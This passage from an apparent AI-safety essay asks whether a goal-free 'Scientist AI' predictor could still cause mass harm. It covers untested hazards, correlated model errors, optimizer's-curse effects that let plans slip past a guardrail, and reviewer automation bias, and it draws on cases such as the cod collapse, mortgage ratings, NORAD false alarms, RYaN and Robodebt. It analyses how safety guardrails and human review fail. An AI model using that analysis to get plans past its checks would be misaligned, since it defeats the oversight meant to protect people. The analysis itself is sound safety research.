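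The trials must also resemble the cases the system will face in use. Three million tests of the flood predictor with the dam closed would establish no upper bound on its failure rate with the dam open.

The available record may be very short for a hazard that has never occurred. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If each year counts as an independent trial, which is a generous assumption given how much arsenals have changed, 80 years without use put the yearly probability below about 3.7%. At 3.7% a year, use within a century would be 98% likely. The record is also compatible with a yearly probability of one in a million, which is one in 10,000 over a century.

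A Bayesian predictor has the same shortage of evidence. Suppose one theory puts the yearly probability at one in a thousand and another at one in a million. Eighty years without the event multiply the odds in favour of the second theory by only 1.08, so the predictor's odds barely change from its prior. For a technology that nobody has used, n is zero and the rule gives no limit.

Engineers can reasonably reply that they rarely estimate small risks by counting failures of the whole system. If a disaster requires two safeguards to fail together, and each passes 3,000 tests, the probability that both fail is below about one in a million, at somewhat lower confidence. That takes 6,000 tests instead of three million. However, the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and testing them separately can't show this, because a single event such as a flood might disable both.

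Scientist AI would reason similarly, by combining causal mechanisms learned from different sources. The 2026 paper requires every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, so that past data provide evidence about new cases. I don't think this is enough, because the flood predictor also meets this condition. The rule connecting rain, released water and depth never changes, but the data contain no information about the part of it that involves the dam. Bengio and colleagues separately require the data to become fully informative about the world's causal structure, but only as the amount of data grows without limit.

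### Missing compute and missing evidence

A predictor may give a bad answer because it has not computed what its evidence implies, or because it lacks the necessary evidence. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues call uncertainty from the first cause "computational uncertainty" and note that more computation reduces it. Most of their proposed remedies address this kind of uncertainty.

More compute lets the predictor search more theories and approximate the posterior more closely. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, since the searcher can measure height at each spot but can't see the next peak. They would also supply every existing human theory, so that the search at least includes those. Using them, the predictor could reveal a hazard that follows from known science but that nobody has worked out.

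Unlimited compute would not help with the dam, because it would only give the average of 1.76 metres more precisely. A closer approximation to the posterior can even make predictions worse when inputs differ from the training data. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles, a cruder approximation, handled many distorted images better than accurate sampling did, because each member of an ensemble is close to a single fitted model.

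Synthetic data has the same limitation. Bengio and colleagues propose using the world model to simulate situations that are rare in real data, and training the predictor on the results. Their example is Go, whose rules fit on a page. AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games generated from those rules. Simulated accidents could likewise prepare a predictor for rare combinations of well-understood events. But the rules of Go are fully known, whereas a simulation of the open dam would have to draw w₂ from the prior, so a predictor trained on it would just learn that prior.

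Wider safety margins also mainly address errors caused by too little compute. Suppose a guardrail is meant to approve only actions with less than a 1% chance of harm, and its network's estimates may be off by up to 0.4 percentage points. It should then approve only actions that the network puts below 0.6%. This margin covers the gap between the network's estimate and the posterior it approximates, but not errors in the posterior itself. Developers could add a further margin for missing evidence, but they would have to choose its size largely by judgment.

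When evidence is missing, abstention is the most useful of these remedies because it lets the predictor decline to answer instead of guessing. Once x₂ reads 3, the middle 90% of the flood predictor's forecasts range from zero to almost 6 metres. A rule that withholds the answer when forecasts disagree this much would work for both the noisy channel and the dam. The rule must use the disagreement as well as the average, because an average of 50% could come from a fair coin or from two theories that flatly contradict each other.

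Abstention fails when the predictor is confidently wrong, as most of the digit classifiers were on images that were not digits. Similarly, a hazard that the predictor misses will not trigger the guardrail in the 2026 paper, which withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds if the system gave no answer.

Abstaining also requires a safe fallback. If an agent proposes an unnecessary experiment, people can decline to run it. But if a predictor abstains on whether to use a barely tested vaccine during a deadly pandemic, the decision falls to people who may have no better evidence, and waiting could lead to many deaths.

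## How one wrong answer becomes a large-scale harm

Even a confident mistake usually does limited damage. A bad forecast spoils one decision, and the next forecast may be right, or wrong in the other direction. Killing millions of people would usually take a great many errors that all contribute to the same harm. A system that wanted the harm would have a reason to make those errors, but nothing in a system without goals coordinates them. This premise is probably the best reason to expect that such a system's errors will do only limited harm.

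In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a mental-health chatbot whose replies pass through a Scientist AI guardrail. They imagine a severe harm that develops gradually, so that the guardrail has to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. Suppose that, among predictors with about the same training loss, 1% make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 would be

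0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

They add that the 1% is only illustrative and that their safety theorem, which limits the chance that training produces a predictor whose answers cause serious harm, does not assume independence. The theorem uses the actual share of predictors that produce the whole harmful pattern, and they acknowledge that this share can't be computed directly in practice.

If the errors were independent, the harm would be very unlikely even if it took far fewer than 10,000 of them. A predictor with a 1% chance of making each error would make about 100 of the 10,000, or roughly one per user, and the chance that it would make 200 or more is below one in 10^16.

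Experiments on language models give the premise some support. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to several models at least 30 times each and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, which recurs every time, and variance is the scatter around that average. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Failures caused by variance look more like industrial accidents than like the result of a plan. Within one model family, larger models made fewer errors, but their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

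The answers in these experiments varied largely because each one was sampled separately. The output of a predictor that returns a probability varies much less. If a thousand hospitals ask it the same question in the same context, they all get nearly the same number, with the same error.

### One false belief behind many answers

The figure of 10^−20,000 treats each wrong approval as a separate mistake. Suppose instead that they all follow from one false statement, such as that urging people to cut off friends who upset them does no lasting harm. Call it B, and suppose that 1% of predictors give it a high probability. Then

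P(all errors) = P(B) × P(all errors | B) + P(not B) × P(all errors | not B) ≈ 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01,

where P(B) is the share of predictors that accept B. Any given error still occurs in 1% of predictors, exactly as before. Only the dependence between the errors has changed.

In practice, B would not determine the guardrail's decision on every reply. If each approval had a 90% chance of being wrong given B, the chance of 10,000 errors in a row would again be tiny, about 10^−458. But the guardrail would still approve about 9,000 harmful replies, which would probably be enough to harm the users.

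A predictor that works well will have many beliefs that are shared across its answers. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to explain a large number of human claims through a single underlying fact, because this makes its theories more compact. If it relied on a false "fact" in this way, the error would affect every answer that depends on it.

Whether Bengio and colleagues' theorem covers the false belief depends on where the belief comes from. The data may have contained evidence against B that training failed to incorporate, so the predictor departed from the posterior. They count such a predictor as dangerous if its answers cause enough harm, and argue that dangerous predictors should be rare. Most ways of missing the posterior by a given amount spread the errors over irrelevant questions, and a false belief should also contradict related statements, which training penalises. They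 concede that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors can vary widely with little effect on training loss. A false belief that affects few questions in training but many in use seems a plausible example of such an error.

Alternatively, the posterior itself may give B a high probability. This could happen if every study in the data followed people for six weeks but the harm takes two years to appear. The theorem does not cover this case, because it measures harm by the posterior's own probabilities, just as the guarantee of caution measures confidence.

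### Different models with the same mistakes

An obvious defence is to consult several systems, which may make different mistakes, but economic pressure may discourage this. Researchers call many decision-makers' reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a single crop that one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse on average, even without an unexpected shock and even when the algorithm is more accurate than each evaluator it replaces.

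In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. Some invented numbers show how the loss arises. One of three candidates is excellent. A human evaluator ranks her first 60% of the time and the algorithm 70% of the time, and otherwise she is equally likely to come second or third. If the firms use separate human evaluators, one of them hires her 88% of the time, because the second firm, using a new ranking, often hires her when the first has missed her. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, and the figure drops to 85%. Yet neither firm gains by switching back to a human evaluator. Each hires her 42.5% of the time when both use the algorithm, and if only one firm switched back, it would hire her 40.5% of the time.

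A loss of three percentage points is far from catastrophic. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2026 paper on a related hiring market, bounds the loss and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The result matters for larger harms mainly because it shows that organisations can each act sensibly and still converge on one predictor, so that they all share its errors.

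Choosing different models offers limited protection, because they often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared origins.

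They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interview from the model-using firms were presumably unsuited to the job, so error does not explain the whole gap.

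Random choice is a weak baseline for the multiple-choice results too, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimated excess agreement can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline for independent models. The choice of baseline matters a great deal for explaining why models agree, but less for the scale of a harm, which depends on how often they fail together for any reason.

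Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail at the same time. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two of them are independent. All three are wrong on a quarter of questions if the number of wrong models is always odd, with the four possible outcomes equally likely, but they are never all wrong if that number is always even.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few of these failures may come from errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would make every model look wrong. An earlier version of Chen's grader gave some wordy models far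 too low a score.

A majority vote among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong, and it often fails on other questions too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the right answer could easily lose the vote.

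A standard formula shows how little extra models add. If N forecasts have errors of equal size, and any two errors have correlation ρ, their average is as good as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had an error correlation of 0.68, which made ten of them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Different small models did only slightly better when they estimated unfamiliar quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). Their correlation was 0.59, so 30 answers were worth 1.65 independent ones, and no number of such answers could be worth more than 1/0.59, or about 1.7.

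### Searching for the best-looking plan

Even independent, unbiased errors can lead to consistent overestimates when someone chooses the option with the highest score. Suppose a planner asks a predictor to score 1,000 equally good plans, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. If the planner picks the plan with the highest score, that score will be on average 3.2 standard deviations too high. If every plan would save 100 lives and the errors have a standard deviation of 20 lives, the predictor will on average estimate that the chosen plan would save about 165. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

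The overstatement grows slowly with the number of plans searched, from 1.5 standard deviations for ten to 2.5 for 100 and almost 4.9 for a million.

Searching through many plans also makes a guardrail less reliable. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a 5% chance of causing harm, and a guardrail blocks any plan whose risk it estimates at more than 1%. If the errors in its estimates, measured in log-odds, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, each plan has about a 5% chance of getting through. About 50 of the 1,000 plans will get through, and the safest-looking one will have an estimated risk of about 0.2%. Someone who keeps revising a plan until the guardrail approves it may never learn that the approval came from an error in the estimate.

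The planner in this example wants a good plan, and the predictor has no preference among them. The search itself picks out the plans that the predictor most overrates. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a version of this problem for models of the world trained in the ordinary way, in which a search for good policies can discover "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Their remedy is to account for uncertainty in a Bayesian way, and with the right prior it works completely. If the true values of the plans have mean *m* and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the Bayesian estimate is

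estimate = *m* + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (score − *m*)

When all the plans are equally good, τ² is zero and every plan gets the same estimate. More generally, a plan's estimate is the average value of plans with the same score, so picking the plan with the highest estimate does not bias that estimate upward.

A wrong prior leaves some of the curse in place. If the predictor's prior gives the plans' true values a standard deviation of 20 when they are all the same, the correction removes only half of the overstatement, and the predicted value of the winning plan is still about 32 lives too high. The remedy also depends on using the exact posterior, but people would use a network that approximates it. If the network badly overrates one plan in 100,000, a search through a million plans will include about ten of these, and they will tend to rank at the top. The network can therefore have a low average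 error rate and still badly overrate the plans that people actually carry out.

Errors shared across plans partly offset this effect. If the errors in the scores have correlation ρ, the expected overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because an error common to all the plans doesn't affect which one scores highest. Sharing a predictor across organisations makes the effect worse, because those that search the same options will choose the same plan, and may all carry it out even though it is overrated.

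### Reviewers who make the same mistake

Human review should work particularly well against a repeated error, which is a serious objection to the idea that one false belief could do enormous damage. If a reviewer catches a given mistake 90% of the time, and ten reviewers each check a different case of it, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers judge independently, but they may not if they see the machine's answer first. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. How much it weakens review depends on whether reviewers defer separately or together. If each reviewer separately has a 50% chance of simply accepting the answer, each misses the mistake 55% of the time, but all ten miss it only about once in 400.

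Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole institution defers, perhaps because staff have one minute per case or must justify every disagreement in writing. The chance that all ten reviewers miss the mistake is then about one half. The average reviewer is no more likely to defer than before, but adding reviewers now barely reduces the chance of missing the mistake.

Reviewers can also fail when they judge for themselves. If every study of the chatbot's advice lasted six weeks, a psychologist who has read those studies has no more evidence of harm that appears later than is available to the predictor.

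Other AI models can review answers, but they tend to share the errors they are supposed to catch. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the answers of others, the grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all three models in a group gave the same wrong answer to about 6% of medical questions.

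A reviewer that makes different errors may be more useful than a more accurate one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two responses was better. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, while the correlation between a leading model and an openly available one was 0.07. The open models were less accurate on that test, so adding one helps only if it is right often enough.

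### When an error becomes catastrophic

Four conditions together can turn a mistake into a catastrophe: wide reach, correlated errors, late detection and irreversible harm. Suppose doctors around the world follow a predictor's advice to give a certain drug to 20,000 new patients a day, and the drug eventually kills one in ten of them. If the first deaths come after three years, almost 22 million people will have taken the drug, and if the harm is irreversible by then, about 2.2 million of them will die.

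Changing any one of the conditions makes the toll much smaller:

- If only one clinic with 20 new patients a day follows the advice, about 2,200 people die.
- If the predictor gives the bad advice for only one patient in a hundred, at random, the toll is about 22,000.
- If the first deaths come within a day and doctors stop at once, about 2,000 people die.
- If patients recover fully once they stop taking the drug, and doctors find the problem before the first deaths, nobody need die.

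Most mistakes probably fail to meet at least one of these conditions, so catastrophes of this kind should be rare. But the conditions are not independent, so the risk can't be estimated by multiplying four small probabilities. A harm that takes years to appear is hard to detect and may be untreatable by then. Wide reach can delay detection further, because if every hospital follows the same advice, there are no untreated patients to compare with.

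## Disasters and near-misses caused by trusted models

Organisations have trusted wrong models many times, sometimes with disastrous results. The models in the best-documented cases were far simpler than Scientist AI. One helped to estimate the number of cod off Newfoundland, and another calculated debts by assuming that people earned their yearly income evenly over the year. None had goals of its own. People still argue about how much each model was to blame, because money and politics also played a part.

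### The Newfoundland cod collapse

In the spring of 1987, Canadian government scientists assessed the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, once one of the largest fish stocks in the world. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, who worked for the fisheries department, later recounted that the assessment projected a 1988 catch of 266,000 tons at a standard cautious fishing rate. The government used such assessments to set quotas, and fishing companies and coastal towns planned around them. By the autumn of 1988, the scientists could see that they had overestimated the stock.

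Nobody can count cod directly, so the scientists relied partly on catch rates, which measure how much fish commercial boats catch for a given amount of fishing. The simplest assumption is that the catch rate is proportional to the stock:

catch rate = q × N

Here N is the size of the stock and q is a constant. But cod may crowd together as they become scarce, and boats go where the fish are. The catch rate might then behave more like

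catch rate = q × N^0.5

where the exponent of 0.5 is only an illustration. If the stock falls by 75%, this catch rate falls by just half. Scientists who assume proportionality will conclude that half the fish remain, when only a quarter do. If they then set a quota meant to take 20% of the fish, the boats will take 40%. Fisheries scientists call this "hyperstability", because the catch rate is more stable than the stock.

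*Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports that between 1981 and 1992, the share of research survey tows that caught less than 100 kg of cod rose from 76% to 97%. The share that caught more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992, then fell to zero. A fleet that could find the dense patches would have noticed little change until then.

Inshore fishers had evidence that might have exposed the error sooner. They used traps and nets fixed near the coast, so they couldn't follow the remaining patches of fish. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* (Hutchings and Ferguson, 2000) found that these fishers reported catch rates falling by 40% for traps and 75% for gillnets between 1980 and 1991. Catch rates fell even though the fishers had increased their effort, switched to smaller mesh and left their gear in the water for longer.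 The official assessments did not give this evidence enough weight to prevent the overestimate.

The government closed the fishery in 1992, which put tens of thousands of people out of work, and did not end the moratorium until 2024.

The overestimate does not fully explain the collapse. Scientists had recognised the error more than three years before the closure, and ministers who feared for jobs were slow to cut the quotas. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, studied six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed and found no shortage of young cod joining the stock, which some people had blamed instead. They calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%. This makes overfishing a more likely cause, but doesn't show how much of the overfishing came from bad estimates. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data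 precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* warns that researchers have not checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against data, and sets out to test the one about catch rates. The overestimate probably allowed too much fishing in the mid-1980s, but it is less clear that an accurate estimate would have led ministers to act in time.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before 2008, banks combined thousands of American home loans into pools and sold claims on the repayments. They divided each pool into slices, called tranches, which took losses in a fixed order, so investors in the senior tranche lost money only after defaults had used up the tranches below it. Rating agencies, chiefly Moody's and Standard & Poor's, used statistical models to estimate each tranche's risk and gave many senior tranches their top rating, triple-A.

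The rating of a senior tranche depends heavily on whether defaults happen together. Suppose a pool has 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the senior tranche loses money if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the tranche has about a one in 50 million chance of losing money.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country. If they do, each mortgage has a 32% chance of default, and otherwise the chance is 2%. The average risk is still 5%, because

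0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%

But if prices fall, more than 20 of the mortgages will almost certainly default, so the senior tranche now has about a one in ten chance of losing money.

An analyst with data only from years without a national fall in house prices would see 2% of the mortgages default, with no sign that the defaults were correlated. The agencies were in roughly this position, with little data on how mortgages performed when prices stagnated or fell, and even less on the new kinds of high-risk loan. The flood predictor whose dam never opened during training had the same problem. More data from the good years would have made the analysts more confident in a wrong estimate of the correlation.

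Banks then made the error worse by combining tranches from many mortgage pools into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which they sliced into new tranches for the agencies to rate. If 100 risky tranches each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that more than 20 fail is about one in 1,200 when they fail independently, but one in ten when a single national fall in house prices would make them all fail.

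Investors relied on the ratings because they couldn't inspect thousands of loans. Some of the banks that arranged the CDOs also trusted the ratings. The US Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that these banks increasingly kept the senior tranches. It concluded that senior executives at Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS apparently did not accept, or perhaps even understand, the risks. This is some evidence of honest error, since a bank that knew the senior tranches were bad would presumably have tried to sell them all.

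The rating agencies had internal evidence they could have used to correct their ratings. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate investigation published in 2011, found that the agencies' analysts knew about lax lending, mortgage fraud and unsustainable house prices. The agencies had warned the public as early as 2003, yet they continued to issue inflated ratings. Investors could compare ratings from more than one agency for most tranches, but a second rating added little because no agency had data from a national fall in house prices.

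In July 2007 the agencies abruptly began to downgrade the securities, first by the hundred and then by the thousand. Many investors then sold assets that had lost their investment-grade status. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the downgrades helped cause the markets for these securities to collapse and damaged financial firms around the world. The correction itself did harm because so many investors had relied on the same ratings and tried to sell at once. Millions of people lost their jobs or homes in the wider crisis.

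The main rival explanation is that the agencies had a financial reason to issue inaccurate ratings. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings, and *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* argues that accurate ratings would have reduced the agencies' revenue. Witt (2010), a former managing director at Moody's, called this arrangement a "glaring conflict of interest" in testimony about the crisis, but added that investors should never have based decisions on a rating alone. Analysts' judgment also affected the ratings, and Griffin and Tang tried to separate its contribution to CDO ratings from that of the models.

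The two explanations are compatible, because an agency that earns more by rating more securities has little reason to search for data that would lower the ratings. An error that pleases its customers can therefore last longer than one that annoys them. Members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission disagreed about the causes of the crisis. Rusch reported that the majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", while four members filed dissenting views.

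### False warnings of nuclear attack, 1979 to 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a massive Soviet strike. Test software simulating such a strike had somehow fed its data into the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an account based on declassified records, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Hartinger (1980), the general in charge of NORAD, reported that months of testing had failed to reproduce the exact fault.

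The next serious alarm, on 3 June 1980, came from a faulty chip. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), traced the alarm to a device that sent NORAD's results to other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The 46-cent chip was randomly changing some of the zeros to twos. The false alarm recurred three days later, while NORAD was trying to find the fault.

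On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. According to RFE/RL, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass warnings up the chain of command. Tension was unusually high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people. The usual explanation for the false warning is that sunlight had reflected off high clouds.

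Leaders on both sides depended on these systems and had only minutes to decide. Robert Gates, then on the White House staff and later the defense secretary, wrote that the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. By his account, a military assistant woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles, then called back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The details are uncertain. The National Security Archive placed the incident in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dated it to June 1980.

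The checks worked in all three cases, largely because people could compare one source of evidence with another. The American system used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket engine and radar to detect the missile itself. In June 1980 neither showed anything. The numbers also didn't fit a real attack, and they differed between command posts. Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites, according to Physics Today. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

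No one died, but the alarms strained relations. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Accounts differ on how close these incidents came to war. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, because starting the bombers' engines only protected the aircraft and an attack would have required many more decisions. Petrov could not have launched an attack himself, and his superiors had further checks. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in criticism summarised by the National Security Archive, that officers might have been much jumpier if the false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

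A short calculation supports him. Suppose a false alarm happens on one night in 500 and a real attack always sets off the alarm. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in 100,000, an alarm raises it to only about 0.5%. In a severe crisis, an officer might put the chance at one in 100, and the same alarm would raise it to about 83%. If radar that detects 99% of real attacks then shows nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. Radar matters most in a crisis, but its evidence may arrive several minutes after the alarm.

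The system's peacetime record is too short to show that the system was safe. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 on which duty officers met to assess a possible threat to North America. Only four led to a meeting of more senior officials, and none reached the final stage, which would have included the president. By the rule of three, 147 successes put the chance of mishandling the next such alarm below about 2%. At almost 100 alarms a year, even a 2% chance would mean about two failures a year. The record also includes no crisis as severe as the one in the calculation.

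NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site and changed the format of its test messages. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. These repairs were sensible, but nobody could promise that they would prevent every false alarm. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that a program change made after 3 June did not immediately detect the error when it recurred on 6 June. About four years after the alarms, Congress's auditors testified in the GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false warnings had not stopped.

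### The Soviet RYaN programme

RYaN, called VRYAN in American documents, was a Soviet effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. It included a computer model run by the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the fullest public description. Officials declassified most of the report in 2015.

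The model combined 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, economic and political strength into one score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, but preferred 70 to leave a margin. By 1984 the score was 45. The experts regarded 40 as the critical threshold, below which the KGB and military leaders would tell the politicians that they could not guarantee the country's security.

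The score measured relative power, so it could fall even if the Soviet Union grew stronger. If Soviet power grew by 2% a year and American power by 5%, a score of 45 would fall to 40 in about four years. The model also contained no direct evidence about whether the United States wanted to attack. Analysts added the assumption that a country with a large enough advantage might strike first, so even an accurate score could have been a poor guide to the danger of war.

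The KGB reportedly sent the model's results to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, once a month. The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because it appeared to put a confusing situation into numbers and most of them had trained as engineers. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, also ordered a worldwide search for signs of an attack. According to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), he made it the KGB's main objective "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike.

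Many of the KGB's specialists on the United States seriously doubted some of Andropov's views and could have acted as a check. But KGB officers generally agreed that the United States might attack if it became much stronger, so they were unlikely to challenge the assumption on which the whole model depended. Soviet military doctrine also held that whoever launched a massive nuclear strike first would have an overwhelming advantage, so a false prediction of an American attack could have led the Soviet Union to start a nuclear war.

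The danger was probably greatest in November 1983, when NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Jones and Hoffman reported in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that Soviet forces in East Germany put fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise did not respond with an alert. The Board judged that they acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance". The exercise ended without a clash, and the Board dated the end of the scare to autumn 1984.

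It is unclear how much of this the computer caused. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the computer's scores, and the model apparently had no connection to military plans. One partly redacted passage includes the claim that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks if its score fell below 40, but the redaction hides the claim's source. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to be afraid. The United States was building up its forces, and the missiles it planned to place in Europe would, by Soviet calculations, cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes.

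American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not really expect a war, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later argued that their fear was genuine. Historians still disagree about how close Able Archer came to starting one. RYaN is good evidence that a government will build a model to estimate when an attack is likely and take the results seriously, but much weaker evidence that such a model nearly caused a war.

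### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government scheme that became known as Robodebt used income averaging to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. If the averaged income was higher than what the person had reported while on benefits, the system inferred a debt.

Averaging gives the right answer only for someone whose income is steady. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income in any of those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her earnings across all 26 fortnights of the year, at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the system will bill her for A$6,500 that she does not owe. Her tax record and her reports are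 both accurate, and the whole debt comes from the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight.

The Department of Human Services used these results to send debt notices. People had several chances to stop the scheme. It continued even though tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. The New Daily (2023) reported that a later inquiry heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about its legality. Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped using averaged income alone to raise debts.

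The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily reported that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

In 2019 a federal court ruled Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawful. The next year the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement. It also reduced to zero all debts raised wholly or partly through income averaging, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

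The model explains less of what went wrong in Robodebt than in the other four cases. Anyone who has worked for part of a year can see why averaging fails, and the head of the inquiry, Catherine Holmes, called the method "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted by the Tasmanian Times (2023). She wrote that she had expected to learn how such a method became part of a government scheme, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. A more accurate model would have produced far fewer false debts, but officials who ignored tribunal rulings and legal advice might also have ignored warnings attached to a better model's results.

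### How far the cases carry over to advanced AI

None of these systems had goals, though the people around them did. These cases show that a system can contribute to serious harm without preferring any outcome. They don't refute the necessity claim, because none of the harms came close to millions of deaths or a lasting collapse of institutions. The false warnings and RYaN are the most relevant cases, even though they did the least actual damage, because a nuclear war could easily have passed that threshold.

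The cases are a poor guide to how often such failures happen. Cod and Robodebt are famous because they went badly wrong, and models that turn out to be right are rarely investigated. The nuclear cases are biased in the other direction. If one of those warnings had led to a full-scale war, there might be nobody left to study it, so the cases available to study are almost certain to be ones in which the checks worked.

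A more capable predictor would also avoid many of these errors. It would account for changes in people's incomes during the year, and it could flag that its mortgage data came only from good years. Officials could ask it how it might be wrong, which they could not usefully ask a NORAD display.

But people are likely to trust a more accurate system more. Officers at NORAD dealt with false indications every day, so they were much less prone to automation bias than people whose system is almost always right. In the earlier calculation, an alarm on an ordinary night meant only a 0.5% chance of a real attack. If engineers make false alarms 100 times rarer, reducing them to one every 50,000 nights, that chance rises to 33%. The better system may well be safer overall because it produces far fewer false alarms. But when one does happen, officers will have good reason to take it seriously, and safety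 will depend much more on whether a second instrument can contradict the first in time.

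## Accurate predictions that bring about harm

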